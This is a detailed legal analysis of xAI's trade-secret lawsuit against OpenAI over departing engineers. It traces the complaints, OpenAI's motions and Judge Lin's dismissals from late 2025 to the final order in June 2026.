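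OpenAI's answer was combative in tone but careful about the alleged copying. OpenAI denied asking for xAI's secrets, receiving them or knowing about them. It said it lacked the knowledge to respond on whether Li and Fraiture had copied files, a response that the federal rules treat as a denial. It gave this response about Fraiture although he had worked at OpenAI for a month, and said it was still investigating.

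OpenAI also denied that Li had given a presentation on 13 July, and its lawyers wrote in the motion that discovery would show "unequivocally" that this had not happened. They argued that even if it had, xAI did not say what secrets the presentation contained, who at OpenAI had seen it, or whether that person had the technical knowledge to recognise a secret. They added that an interviewer has no reason to assume that a candidate is revealing something he should not. This last point is the weakest because, as with Dana's interview, it depends on what was on the slides.

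### Pay, contacts and other explanations

OpenAI offered innocent explanations for the circumstances that xAI cited as evidence of inducement. It argued that recruiters talk to candidates shortly before they resign as part of their job, and that high pay proved little in a market where xAI itself admitted spending "immense" sums on researchers. OpenAI said xAI would have needed to allege that OpenAI offered Li and Fraiture more than they were worth without any stolen secrets, and that xAI had not done so.

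Two of the decisions OpenAI cited, both from 2020, involved similar evidence. In *CleanFish v. Sims*, a supplier was in continual contact with an employee who was allegedly taking the plaintiff's secrets, and the court found that the contact was consistent with an innocent explanation. In *Arthur J. Gallagher v. Tarantino*, a competitor's pay scheme gave departing employees a financial incentive to take secrets. The court still dismissed the claim that the competitor had directed the theft, because the employees "could well have taken the trade secrets" without its knowledge. The second case is close to xAI's theory about pay, though OpenAI's lawyers chose cases that helped their side.

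To explain the number of departures, OpenAI also said in its answer that staff were leaving xAI for many destinations because of Musk's management, punishing hours, doubts about the company's future and Grok's antisemitic posts that July. Four senior people had resigned within a few months, and none of them went to OpenAI: xAI's general counsel, another senior lawyer, a co-founder who led its engineering and the chief executive of X, its social network. xAI's own founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Eight people leaving for one competitor is still a noticeable cluster, but much less suspicious if xAI was losing senior people anyway.

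OpenAI said it tells new employees that it does not want other companies' confidential information and makes them agree not to bring or use any. The agreement is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence of whether a particular employee kept to it.

The two companies also disagreed about what had happened before the lawsuit. Musk wrote on X, in a post quoted by Courthouse News, "We sent them many warning letters, but they continued to cheat." OpenAI said that its lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI which information was missing, so that they could check whether any had reached OpenAI, and that xAI had not replied. The disagreement matters because, as in Dana's case, a new employer can become liable for using files if a letter identifies them, but has much less to act on if the letter is vague.

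### Was the suit meant to stop people leaving?

OpenAI claimed that the real purpose of the lawsuit was to "bully and threaten" employees who had left xAI and to discourage others from following them. It pointed out that xAI had publicised the case at once but waited five days to serve the complaint, and had not asked for a restraining order against OpenAI, though it had asked for one against Li. Among its fourteen defences, OpenAI also asserted that xAI had sued in bad faith, a finding that could entitle OpenAI to its legal fees.

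The best support for this claim is that xAI named the five employees in a widely reported lawsuit without accusing them of taking anything. Other staff might well conclude that the same could happen to them. OpenAI asked Lin to strike the two paragraphs about the five if she let the case go ahead, arguing that the paragraphs were irrelevant, damaged innocent people's reputations and would lead to expensive discovery. xAI's delay in serving the complaint is much weaker evidence, since it lasted only five days. Even good evidence that xAI wanted to frighten its staff would not have answered the accusation that OpenAI had induced a theft, because a company with that motive can still have a valid claim.

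### What xAI added in October

About two weeks after OpenAI's motion, xAI filed its first amended complaint. It did not need Lin's permission, because the federal rules let a plaintiff amend once within 21 days of receiving a motion to dismiss. The new version ran to 34 pages, with exhibits that included employment agreements and Lin's restraining order against Li. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI now identified four kinds of information as trade secrets:

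- **Model code and training methods.** This covered Grok's source code and architecture, how xAI trained and fine-tuned it, how it split text into the units the model processes, and how it tuned the model for safety.
- **Computing infrastructure.** xAI claimed its designs for the clusters of machines that run Grok for users, and its way of sharing out work among their processors.
- **Data-centre construction.** These secrets included its methods for cabling, power distribution and cooling.
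- **Business plans.** xAI listed product roadmaps, internal performance figures, suppliers and their prices, and the direction of future research.

xAI also described how it protected this information. It said that only a small group of engineers and executives could see Grok's code and the data-centre specifications. Employees signed confidentiality agreements and had to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, to reach cloud storage. The company limited transfers to outside accounts, watched for unusual downloads, and asked departing staff to certify that they had returned or deleted everything.

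OpenAI had already disputed the strength of xAI's security. It said that xAI had employees discuss work in personal messaging apps on their own phones, and in some cases kept sending company information to those phones after the employees had left the company and tried to leave the chats. If so, that may also explain why some former employees still had work chats. xAI's monitoring recorded Li's alleged upload, but the company noticed it only 17 days later, after he had left. However, the DTSA requires only reasonable measures, and the ones xAI listed are typical.

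Belanger also reports that Li, one of the engineers, had connected ChatGPT to the cloud account to which he allegedly uploaded the code. Connecting an account this way can let the chatbot read files stored there, so the code might have reached OpenAI's computers that way. xAI gave no facts showing that anyone at OpenAI had opened the files or asked for them.

The amendment made OpenAI's motion moot, because an amended complaint replaces the original entirely. Lin confirmed this in an order on 28 October. She did not rule on any of OpenAI's arguments, and OpenAI could make them again in a new motion against the amended complaint.

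Beck Reed Riden thought at the time that xAI had strengthened the weakest parts of its case, but that was probably too generous. Much of the added detail described what the secrets were and how xAI guarded them, neither of which OpenAI had challenged in its motion. OpenAI had argued that xAI said almost nothing about OpenAI's own conduct. The firm's October summary does say that xAI now accused OpenAI of building the stolen methods into its training systems. But after the February dismissal, Tishler (2026) wrote in *XAI V. OpenAI* that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received any of the secrets, incorporated them into its systems, or made either engineer's job depend on handing them over.

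## February 2026: the first dismissal

OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended complaint too, and Judge Lin set a hearing for 3 February 2026. Four days before the hearing, she gave both sides her tentative ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026). She was inclined to grant OpenAI's motion in full and to let xAI amend its complaint again. A tentative ruling lets lawyers focus the hearing on the judge's concerns, and Lin could still change her mind. She told the lawyers to be ready to discuss her reasoning but did not allow written replies.

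xAI wanted the court to infer that Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer who allegedly copied source code and then went to work at OpenAI, had used the code in his new job. In the notice, Lin wrote, "That is a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession." Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) quoted the line on the eve of the hearing. Merely having a secret is not misappropriation, so xAI had to persuade her that it was alleging something more.

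At the hearing, xAI's lawyers asked the judge to stop looking at the employees separately. They argued that the "whole gestalt" of the allegations was enough, according to *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit* (Atkins, 2026). They also said they could not have evidence of OpenAI's encouragement before discovery.

On 24 February, Lin dismissed the complaint in a 15-page order that largely followed her tentative view. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted by Daily Journal. xAI's allegations instead concerned "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", as Bloomberg Law quoted her.

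### Why contact with a recruiter did not suggest encouragement

xAI's inducement theory required facts from which a court could infer that OpenAI told or encouraged the engineers to copy code. Lin accepted, as she had to at this stage, that Li and Fraiture had both copied code, but found no indication that OpenAI had asked them to.

The timing did not show that OpenAI had asked either man to take the code. Both allegedly copied it while they were discussing jobs with OpenAI or just after, but an engineer who wants to take his employer's code will usually do so when he expects to leave, whether or not anybody has asked him to.

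It didn't help xAI much either that both men dealt with the same recruiter, Tifa Chen. Engineers with similar skills who leave the same company may easily have the same recruiter. Her contact with one man would have mattered much more if she had said something improper to the other, but xAI could not point to any such remark. It alleged that she used Signal and sent Li a link to online storage, but neither suggested that she had asked for code.

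That left Chen's message, "nw!", which xAI read as "no way!" and OpenAI read as "no worries". In the January notice, Lin called it a "positive reaction", which is closer to xAI's reading. But she also noted that Chen was reacting to "an unknown statement". Li might have told Chen that he had the code, that he had decided to resign, or almost anything else.

Chen replied about four hours after the download, so her reply could not have prompted it. But if Li did tell her about the code, the exchange would still have been very damaging to OpenAI, because the company sent him a job offer three days later, and an employer that makes an offer after learning of a theft appears to approve of it. Li's half of the exchange was therefore probably the most valuable evidence that xAI lacked.

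### The argument from the whole pattern

xAI's case is at its strongest when the facts are put side by side. Within a single week, two engineers with access to Grok's source code copied it. Both were talking to OpenAI, through one recruiter, on an app that conceals messages from outsiders. One of them had allegedly revealed secrets in an interview presentation, and he received his offer only after he had taken the code. Six more colleagues left for OpenAI at around the same time, and one of these later tried to open an xAI document about data centres from his new job. Any of this could be a coincidence, xAI could say, but it is much less likely that all of it is. It could add that people who arrange a theft seldom put the instruction where the victim can read it, so a court that insists on seeing the instruction first will mostly protect careful wrongdoers.

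This is a respectable argument, and the law allows plaintiffs to build a case from circumstantial evidence. Lin seems to have taken it seriously. In January she had mostly considered the employees one at a time, but by February she had added a passage about the pattern, which Daily Journal quotes. She acknowledged that several employees took confidential information at around the same time, and that two of them were in touch with the same recruiter on an encrypted app when they did so. "Without more," she wrote, this did not make it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged them. Courthouse News Service also reports that she found the facts insufficient whether she considered them individually or together.

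Her answer is mostly right. Weak facts add up only if each is more likely if OpenAI did wrong than if it didn't, and only if they don't all have the same innocent cause. Most of xAI's facts do share an innocent cause, because OpenAI was hiring from xAI. That alone would produce a cluster of departures, a common recruiter, private messages, and offers that arrive just as people are preparing to leave. Treating each of these as a separate coincidence counts the recruitment drive several times.

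A recruitment drive does not explain why two engineers would copy source code within a week. But each man could have had his own motive. Li allegedly copied the code before he had an offer and Fraiture after he had accepted one, a difference one would not expect from a common scheme. xAI did not accuse any of the other six of taking source code, which counts against the theory that OpenAI was hiring people to get it.

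Lin's answer is less satisfying on the interview presentation. The passage about the pattern does not mention the presentation, although it bears more directly on OpenAI's own conduct than the dates of anyone's downloads do. If Li revealed secrets on 13 July and OpenAI kept courting him, he might well have concluded that more secrets would be welcome. A judge who considers the presentation by itself could miss that. But the combined argument depends on whether OpenAI's interviewers realised they were hearing secrets. If they did not, they were just pursuing a good candidate, and xAI had alleged nothing to show that they did.

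### No secret traced to OpenAI

OpenAI could also have been directly liable, even without encouraging anyone, if it had acquired, disclosed or used a secret itself. But xAI traced the source code only to Li's cloud account and Fraiture's personal device, not to OpenAI.

The presentation was the only way information might have reached OpenAI's staff. OpenAI denies that Li gave one, but Lin had to assume that he did. She rejected the claim because xAI alleged no facts suggesting that OpenAI knew Li was revealing a trade secret. Her later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, quotes the test she used in the February order.

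The test is essentially the one OpenAI's lawyers had urged in October. It requires the company to have had reason to know both that the information was a trade secret and that Li should not have been sharing it. This is demanding, because an interviewer may think a candidate is being indiscreet without having reason to think the information is valuable and closely guarded enough to be a trade secret. Another may recognise a clever training method but assume the candidate is free to discuss it. To satisfy both parts, xAI needed to describe who was in the room and what Li showed them.

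Beck Reed Riden's October summary of the same complaint is hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's account. According to the summary, xAI alleged that Li had opened the accounts holding its code from OpenAI's network, and that OpenAI found out while he was joining the company. The summary also includes an allegation that the finance executive took a confidential plan for expanding data centres to his new job. Lin discussed none of this in January and wrote that Li never worked at OpenAI. A judge is very unlikely to have ignored a specific allegation that someone opened stolen code on OpenAI's own network, so the summary probably overstated xAI's allegations.

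### Eight employees and no alleged use

xAI's other theory was vicarious liability. Lin applied the rule from her own decision in *Flexport*, which turns on what happens to the secrets after the employee starts work. In the January notice she added that the use must fall within the scope of the job and be meant at least partly to benefit the employer, "though the employer may forbid it". OpenAI's agreements telling new staff not to bring other companies' secrets would therefore not have protected it if one of them had done so and used them for its work.

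The rule excluded the downloads themselves because Li and Fraiture still worked for xAI when they allegedly copied the code. OpenAI had no authority over either man yet, and neither was working for it. xAI needed at least one employee who had used a secret after joining OpenAI, so Lin considered each of the eight employees.

Li was the easiest to rule out because he never joined OpenAI. Two others did join, but xAI described no specific act by either of them.

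The finance executive had refused to sign a termination certificate and had sent xAI an obscene reply. xAI treated this as a sign that he had something to hide. Lin rightly replied that employees can have many reasons for being hostile to a company they are leaving. He may still have kept something, but xAI could not name a document he had taken, let alone one he had used at OpenAI.

Two more had kept xAI work chats on their own devices and later shared information from them with a third party. Lin found that xAI had not shown why the chats contained trade secrets rather than ordinary company business. She also found that xAI had not explained how sharing the information with an unnamed third party was part of anyone's job at OpenAI or benefited OpenAI.

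The seventh employee allegedly tried to open an internal xAI document on data-centre optimisation after changing jobs, but failed. Federal criminal law punishes attempts to steal trade secrets, but a failed attempt is not misappropriation under the DTSA. At most, it is evidence that he wanted the document. xAI did not allege that anyone at OpenAI had asked him to get it.

This left Fraiture, who allegedly copied source code about a month before he started at OpenAI. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes the February order on him at length. Lin presumed that his new role was similar to his old one. But xAI had not alleged that he used the secrets at OpenAI, and she would not infer that he had from the copying and the similar work.

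The passage that Nathan and colleagues reproduce no longer includes her phrase about a hair's breadth. Instead, she wrote that a ruling for xAI would "undercut the well-established principle" on mere possession. She repeated her January warning about the risk to every employer that unknowingly hires someone who has taken files.

The warning is a little overstated. A ruling for xAI at this stage would have let it demand OpenAI's records, but would not have made OpenAI pay. Lin could also have limited the inference to people who copy source code days before taking the same kind of job at a direct competitor, which most recruits don't do. But access to a rival's engineering records is very valuable in itself. If one dishonest recruit were enough to get it, a company would have a strong reason to sue whenever it caught a departing engineer with its files.

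Beck Reed Riden places the ruling in California's tradition of rejecting "inevitable disclosure". The comparison is fair, but it understates the strength of xAI's argument. Inevitable disclosure usually concerns what a person remembers, whereas Fraiture allegedly copied files, and someone who copies code presumably intends to use it. xAI's own allegation that he deleted the code before he started weakened this inference.

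### What the restraining order cost xAI

xAI's best evidence of copying was against Li, but OpenAI could not be vicariously liable for his actions because he never worked there. This was partly because xAI had obtained a restraining order against him in September 2025, after which OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

Sarah Tishler of Beck Reed Riden concluded from this that an early victory against an employee can undermine a later claim against the company that recruited him, and that lawyers should consider this risk when deciding what to ask for first. She also accepted that xAI probably needed the order to protect itself.

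The order probably hurt xAI's case less than this suggests. If Li had started work at OpenAI, xAI would still have lacked facts showing that he used the code he had allegedly taken, as it did with Fraiture. It would have gained a claim only if Li had then used the code and left evidence that xAI could find. The order also had no effect on the inducement theory or the claim about the presentation, both of which concerned events in July. And xAI could hardly have let an engineer who allegedly held its whole code base go to work for its main competitor in the hope of a stronger lawsuit. Preventing harm with an injunction leaves less to sue over, but most owners of trade secrets would accept that.

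The order did not help xAI against OpenAI either. xAI had attached a copy to its amended complaint, and Beck Reed Riden thought in October that this strengthened xAI's case. But Lin did not treat the evidence against Li as evidence against OpenAI.

### The unfair-competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful or unfair business conduct. xAI alleged that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful because it violated the DTSA, and unfair because it harmed competition.

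OpenAI had argued in October that the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act displaces such claims, and in January Lin was inclined to reject both versions on that ground. She cited a 2024 decision from the same district, *Mattson Technology v. Applied Materials*. A claim that borrows a DTSA violation is plainly about misappropriation. Rejecting the unfairness claim took more argument, because xAI said that poaching its staff had harmed competition even apart from the secrets. Lin answered that every allegation about poaching described it as a way of getting secrets, and that xAI had given no other reason why hiring these people was anticompetitive.

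It would have had trouble finding one in California, where the law strongly protects people's freedom to change jobs. As Nathan and colleagues note, the state voids noncompete agreements in employment contracts, even narrow ones, unless a statutory exception applies. A company that cannot legally bar its engineers from joining a competitor would have difficulty arguing that the competitor acted unfairly just by hiring them.

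According to Daily Journal, the February order rejected the claim for a simpler reason, which was that the claim relied on insufficient allegations of misappropriation. If that was the only reason, better allegations might have revived both the claim and xAI's case under the DTSA. But if the state trade-secret act displaced the claim, xAI would lose it even after repairing the DTSA case. Daily Journal's summary is brief, and Lin may have relied on both grounds.

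xAI never tested the point, because it left the claim out of its next complaint. It gave up little by doing so. A private plaintiff can get restitution or an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law but not damages, and the DTSA offers damages as well as injunctions.

### Permission to try again

Lin gave xAI until 17 March to file a second amended complaint. It could correct the faults she had identified, but needed her permission to add new claims or parties. Federal judges usually let a plaintiff amend unless another attempt would be pointless. xAI had already amended once, but before any ruling, so this was the first time the judge had told it what was missing. An amendment could also fix the fault, because Lin had held only that xAI gave too few facts to make OpenAI's alleged conduct plausible, not that the conduct would have been lawful.

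One remark from a recruiter might have been enough to support the claim of inducement. The obvious place to look was whatever Li wrote before Chen replied "nw!". If Chen or her colleagues had also approached engineers who stayed at xAI, the company could have asked them, without a court order, whether OpenAI had hinted that it would like to see some code. Such a hint to a third engineer would have made the contacts with Li and Fraiture look much more like inducement.

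To base a claim on Li's presentation, xAI needed to say who had attended, how much technical detail Li had given them, and why they should have realised that he was not allowed to share it. This was the most promising way to fix the complaint, because the event involved OpenAI's own staff and xAI might be able to find Li's slides.

Vicarious liability required some sign that Fraiture, or another of the recruits, had used a secret at OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden cites *Autodesk v. ZWCAD Software* (2015), a case about an older kind of software, as an example of what can suffice. Autodesk alleged that ZWCAD's program had the same quirks and bugs as its own, and that ZWCAD could have introduced them only by copying large parts of the code. The court let the case continue. A stolen training method is much less likely to leave such visible signs in a chatbot, so xAI would probably have needed a witness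 from inside OpenAI or a record of Fraiture opening the files after 2 September.

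## March 2026: xAI's last complaint

In February Judge Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. xAI instead asked her to pause the case against OpenAI for six months while it gathered evidence in other litigation. It argued that amending without that evidence would put it at an unfair disadvantage. The other litigation was evidently its suit against Xuechen Li, the engineer it accuses of copying its files. According to heise online's *AI secrets*, xAI hoped that suit would turn up new evidence against OpenAI.

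Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the request for a pause an attempt to "bully" former xAI employees. OpenAI had said the same of the whole lawsuit in October, but the criticism fits the pause slightly better, because xAI could have spent six months pursuing its former staff in other cases while its accusation against their new employer stayed open and OpenAI had no live complaint to challenge. Refusing the pause did not protect Li, however, because xAI could still question him in his own case.

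Lin refused on 9 March, eight days before the deadline. She wrote that xAI should have finished investigating "before filing suit, not after", and that it should not have sued OpenAI at all if it lacked the facts to state its claims.

Read literally, Lin's point is stricter than the federal rules. Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a complaint, but it lets them include an allegation that discovery will probably support, if they label it as such. It is harder to dispute the narrower point that no deadline forced xAI to sue before it had enough facts. After suing Li in August 2025, xAI could have waited to see what that case produced and still sued OpenAI in 2027, within the DTSA's three-year limit. Instead, it sued OpenAI four weeks later. A company that believes a competitor is using its secrets has good reason to hurry, but one would then expect it to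 seek an emergency order against that competitor. In the autumn of 2025, xAI sought one only against Li.

### One presentation instead of eight departures

xAI filed its second amended complaint later in March. The previous version had concerned eight people who left for OpenAI. The new one centred on Li, and above all on a presentation that he allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI dropped its claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, so only the DTSA claim remained.

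xAI defended this complaint on two theories, according to the June order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It argued that OpenAI had induced Li to misappropriate secrets while he still worked for xAI, and that Li had disclosed secrets to OpenAI in the presentation. xAI no longer argued that OpenAI was vicariously liable for Jimmy Fraiture, the engineer who allegedly copied source code and then joined OpenAI, or for any of the other recruits.

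This was probably xAI's best option, since the presentation involved OpenAI's own engineers. But xAI had told Lin in February that the overall pattern mattered more than any one employee, and it now had little evidence of a pattern. xAI also stood to win less, because the disclosure theory covered what Li told his interviewers about training Grok but not the source code, which xAI had never traced to OpenAI.

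xAI tied the presentation to Grok 4, the model it released in July 2025, the same month in which it says Li presented. It described Li as a senior engineer responsible for the model's post-training and reinforcement learning. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing, when developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods. The model attempts many answers, and the training process strengthens whatever produced the ones that scored well. According to xAI, OpenAI was "lagging" in both areas and went after Li for that reason.

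The timing mattered to xAI because news of Grok 4's strong results had spread widely. xAI argued that OpenAI's interviewers would therefore have understood the value of the methods behind the model. That is a fair inference, but it does less to show that the methods were secret, since a successful model may rest partly on techniques that every leading laboratory already uses. A company that is behind in some field also has an ordinary reason to hire a specialist in it.

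### What Li is said to have revealed

xAI's account of the recruitment contained more detail than before. It said that OpenAI typically asks candidates to present a past project, and that engineers like Li usually cover the technical side. Li spoke to OpenAI's head of research about where he would fit best, and in that conversation described his work on post-training and reinforcement learning. OpenAI also scheduled meetings for him with leaders of its teams in those fields. From all this xAI concluded that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that asking Li to present his work was "tantamount to" asking about xAI's methods.

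The people who interviewed him during the presentation, xAI said, were OpenAI engineers working on post-training, reinforcement learning or both. It then went through his slides:

- Slide 2 covered xAI's training "recipes" (its choice of data, methods and settings) and its checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.
- Slide 3 dealt with the sources of problems in post-training.
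- Slides 5 to 7 compared the recipes xAI had tried and showed which had worked best.
- Slides 8 to 10 described its experience with different training methods, including particular features of its internal training.
- Slide 13 concerned how xAI trained the model's behaviour.
- Slide 14 set out problems xAI had found in its training.

Much of this information is about what had gone wrong. It can be valuable to a competitor, because a laboratory that knows which training runs failed elsewhere does not have to pay to repeat them. xAI said one of its own engineers had confirmed that the slides disclosed several of its trade secrets.

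xAI argued that the interviewers' expertise and Grok 4's reputation gave them reason to know they were hearing a trade secret. It argued that they should also have known Li was not free to share it, because the first page of the slides bore the words "confidential material" and AI companies commonly make their engineers sign confidentiality agreements. The interviewers had presumably signed such agreements themselves, so xAI thought they should have realised that Li was breaking his.

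The argument about industry practice is too broad. If nearly every AI engineer has signed a confidentiality agreement, then every technical interview in the industry would put the interviewer on notice, including xAI's own interviews with its rivals' engineers. The label on the slides is better evidence because it concerns this specific presentation, but its value depends on whether anyone at OpenAI saw or heard it.

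xAI left that open. It alleged that Li had shared the contents of the slides either by displaying them or by talking through them, without committing itself to one or the other. Nor did it file a copy of the slides with the complaint. It had an obvious reason not to publish them, but federal courts can let a party file trade secrets under seal, so Lin could have read them privately. In June she found that xAI's description was not enough to show what the interviewers knew.

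OpenAI had already denied that Li gave any presentation on 13 July, the date xAI first alleged. That day was a Sunday, which is an unusual but possible day for a panel interview. The slides are much stronger evidence that someone prepared a talk than that Li delivered it to OpenAI.

xAI used the presentation to support its inducement theory as well. Its lawyers argued that a candidate who reveals his employer's secrets "should have been a red flag" to OpenAI, and that by continuing to court him it encouraged him to take more. This sits awkwardly with the original complaint, in which OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with the presentation. A recruiter could be both interested and unsatisfied, so the versions do not strictly conflict, but the change of emphasis suggests that xAI was working out OpenAI's motives from the order of events, without a witness or a message to go on.

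### How OpenAI attacked the new version

OpenAI moved to dismiss again on 31 March. It argued that the additions focused on Li and the finance executive "and not on OpenAI's conduct", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI moves for dismissal of x.Ai's amended US claim of trade secret* (2026). It also repeated that it did not need secrets from a company that was losing customers and staff.

This was partly unfair, because xAI had alleged acts by OpenAI: the request for a presentation, the conversation with the head of research and the choice of interviewers. xAI's problem was that a company filling a specialist job would do the same with an honest candidate. OpenAI's criticism was fairer about the executive, because neither of the theories xAI went on to defend depended on him, regardless of what it had added about him.

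xAI's lawyers replied that Li's case was different from an ordinary interview. Asking candidates about their experience was one thing, they wrote, and asking for a technical presentation on a competitor's proprietary methods was another. The distinction is sound, and most companies would recognise it. But by xAI's own account, OpenAI had asked Li to present technical aspects of a project. The word "proprietary" came from xAI's lawyers, who had no invitation or message in which OpenAI had asked for anything of the kind.

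OpenAI filed the final written argument on 21 April. It described xAI's defence as speculation about an "alleged presentation", according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing of x.Ai's US trade secret* (2026), and reminded Lin of the pause she had refused. OpenAI also used xAI's request for more time against it, arguing that if xAI had needed discovery to write an adequate complaint, it had sued before it had any grounds. The argument is good but goes slightly too far, since a plaintiff can reasonably want more evidence without conceding that it has none.

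### Evidence in OpenAI's files

The argument about access to evidence had begun before the first dismissal. In January, Lin said she was inclined to hold off discovery until she had heard OpenAI's motion, as Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. She also suggested using the controls from patent cases, which often allow only outside lawyers and approved experts to inspect a competitor's source code.

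xAI's difficulty was real. If an OpenAI recruiter had hinted that Li should bring something with him, the hint would be in the recruiter's messages or in the memory of people who now had every reason to keep quiet. If the interviewers had recognised a secret, their notes or their conversation afterwards might show it. xAI could see none of this, as its lawyers had complained at the February hearing, and a company that had in fact induced a theft through private messages would benefit from exactly that problem.

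In *Park v. Thompson* (2017), a woman accused a detective of frightening off a witness for her defence. The Ninth Circuit accepted that plaintiffs may plead on information and belief when the defendant holds the relevant facts. But the Supreme Court had said in *Iqbal* that a plaintiff "armed with nothing more than conclusions" is not entitled to discovery, and in *Mujica v. AirScan* (2014) the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff must meet the pleading standard before discovery begins.

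This order of events is mostly due to cost. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court worried that the expense of discovery would push defendants to settle weak cases, and doubted that judges could keep discovery under control. A company may also be tempted to sue a direct competitor just to see its records.

Patent-style controls would reduce the risk of exposing secrets but would do little about the expense. Lin could in principle have ordered OpenAI to hand over only the recruiter's messages with Li and the interview schedule for July 2025, which might have dealt with both problems. OpenAI was confident that discovery would disprove the presentation, so this small disclosure might have ended the dispute quickly. The objection is that every plaintiff with a complaint short on facts would ask for the same order, and *Mujica* gave Lin little room to grant it. She was right on the law as it stood, but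 that law makes even a guilty recruiter very hard to sue if the only evidence is in the company's own systems.

### What xAI could have learned from the case against Li

xAI was better placed than most plaintiffs, because Lin had let it seek evidence from third parties in Li's case since September 2025. By the time she refused the pause, xAI had held that permission for six months, the same length of time that it was now requesting.

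xAI could have used the permission to subpoena OpenAI for the invitation to the presentation, the names of the people who attended and any slides that Li sent. All of these bear on whether Li disclosed secrets, which was part of the case against him. It is not known whether xAI tried. The interviewers' private notes and internal discussions would have been harder to get, because OpenAI could have objected that its own state of mind had nothing to do with Li's liability. The Li case was therefore a much more promising source of facts about the presentation than of evidence of what OpenAI knew, which was the larger gap.

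xAI probably had some of the material from the start. OpenAI said xAI had access to Li's email. xAI also seems to have known about the slides when it first sued, because OpenAI specifically denied in its October answer that Li "presented slides". If xAI had the slides by then, it is odd that it took another six months, and a third attempt, to describe them slide by slide.

When xAI asked Li in the separate case whether he had shared its trade secrets with OpenAI, he invoked the Fifth Amendment. xAI cited his refusal to answer in the new complaint and asked Lin to infer that he had shared them. Even that inference would not have established what the people he spoke to at OpenAI knew.

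The criminal investigation might eventually have produced more evidence, including Li's side of the exchange with OpenAI's recruiter if it was on the devices that agents had seized. But xAI could not control when prosecutors would act or what they would release, and a six-month pause would have ended in September 2026 with no known charge against Li.

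## June 2026: why the judge ended the case

On 15 June 2026, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed xAI's second amended complaint in a seven-page order. She rejected xAI's two remaining theories: that OpenAI had induced Xuechen Li to misappropriate secrets, and that Li had disclosed secrets in his interview presentation.

Lin made three rulings against these theories. Inviting a candidate to talk about past work is not, by itself, inducement. The facts xAI alleged did not suggest that OpenAI's engineers knew, or had reason to know, that Li was revealing trade secrets. And even if they had known, merely hearing the secrets would not have been misappropriation. She then refused to let xAI amend its complaint again because she thought another attempt would be futile.

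None of the three rulings would have been enough to dismiss the whole case.

| Ruling | Effect on the inducement theory | Effect on the disclosure theory |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about past work is routine. | Defeats the argument that the invitation was inducement | None |
| xAI did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knew or had reason to know. | Defeats the argument that OpenAI encouraged Li by staying interested in him | Defeats it |
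| Passive receipt is not acquisition. | None | Defeats it |

The dismissal depended on Lin's rulings on routine questions and on knowledge. The ruling on passive receipt was a second reason to reject the disclosure theory, and the dismissal would stand without it. Lin's finding that amendment would be futile made the dismissal final, but it was not a reason to dismiss the complaint.

### Asking about past work

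xAI's inducement theory had failed in February because nothing in the complaint suggested that OpenAI "told or encouraged" anyone to take information. In its new complaint, xAI relied on OpenAI's invitation to Li to present his work.

Lin thought xAI was confusing questions about a candidate's experience with encouragement to reveal secrets. She called such questions "a routine part of the hiring process" and held that asking one does not by itself suggest that the employer wants confidential information. She wrote that a ruling for xAI could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

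Her concern is realistic. A company can hardly choose an engineer without asking what the person has built, and most experienced candidates have a duty to keep someone's secrets. Under xAI's approach, an ordinary question followed by a leak could be enough to get past a motion to dismiss, and the company would then have to pay for discovery because of a disclosure it could not control. To win, the former employer would still have to show that the candidate had revealed a real trade secret.

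Lin's ruling rested on the lack of facts suggesting that a talk on reinforcement learning and post-training would "necessitate the disclosure of trade secrets", not on a rule that employers may ask candidates anything. An engineer can usually discuss such work at several levels of detail. He might explain why a training run became unstable and how he found the fault, using published methods, without revealing the settings his employer chose. If xAI had alleged facts showing that nobody could say anything technical about Grok 4's training without giving away a secret, the invitation to give the talk would have looked much more like a request for trade secrets.

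The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* attributes a harsher remark to Lin, that xAI had tried to recast ordinary Silicon Valley hiring as a conspiracy. The article does not put this in quotation marks, and Lin wrote nothing of the kind in the June order, where the word "conspiracy" does not appear. The closest passage is the one on questions about past work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarised that passage more carefully, reporting that xAI had tried to present "routine" parts of hiring as nefarious, though only the word "routine" is Lin's.

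### What the interviewers had reason to know

xAI also argued that OpenAI had induced Li by continuing to court him after he revealed secrets in the presentation. Lin did not reject this in principle. She wrote that continued interest "could potentially demonstrate inducement", but only if OpenAI knew or should have known that Li had disclosed trade secrets. Former employers may find this useful in other cases. A company that realises a candidate is leaking secrets, and responds by offering him a job, may be encouraging him to bring more.

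The disclosure theory depended on the same question. Under the two-part test Lin had used in February, xAI first had to show that the interviewers would have recognised a trade secret, and Lin found that it had not done so.

The main difficulty was that xAI had listed the subjects of Li's slides but had not said how much he revealed about each. A slide comparing training "recipes" could contain a table of exact settings and results, or one sentence saying that more varied data had helped. An expert would immediately see that a competitor might want to protect the table, but probably wouldn't think the same of the sentence. xAI could have cleared this up by filing the slides, and Lin noted that it had not.

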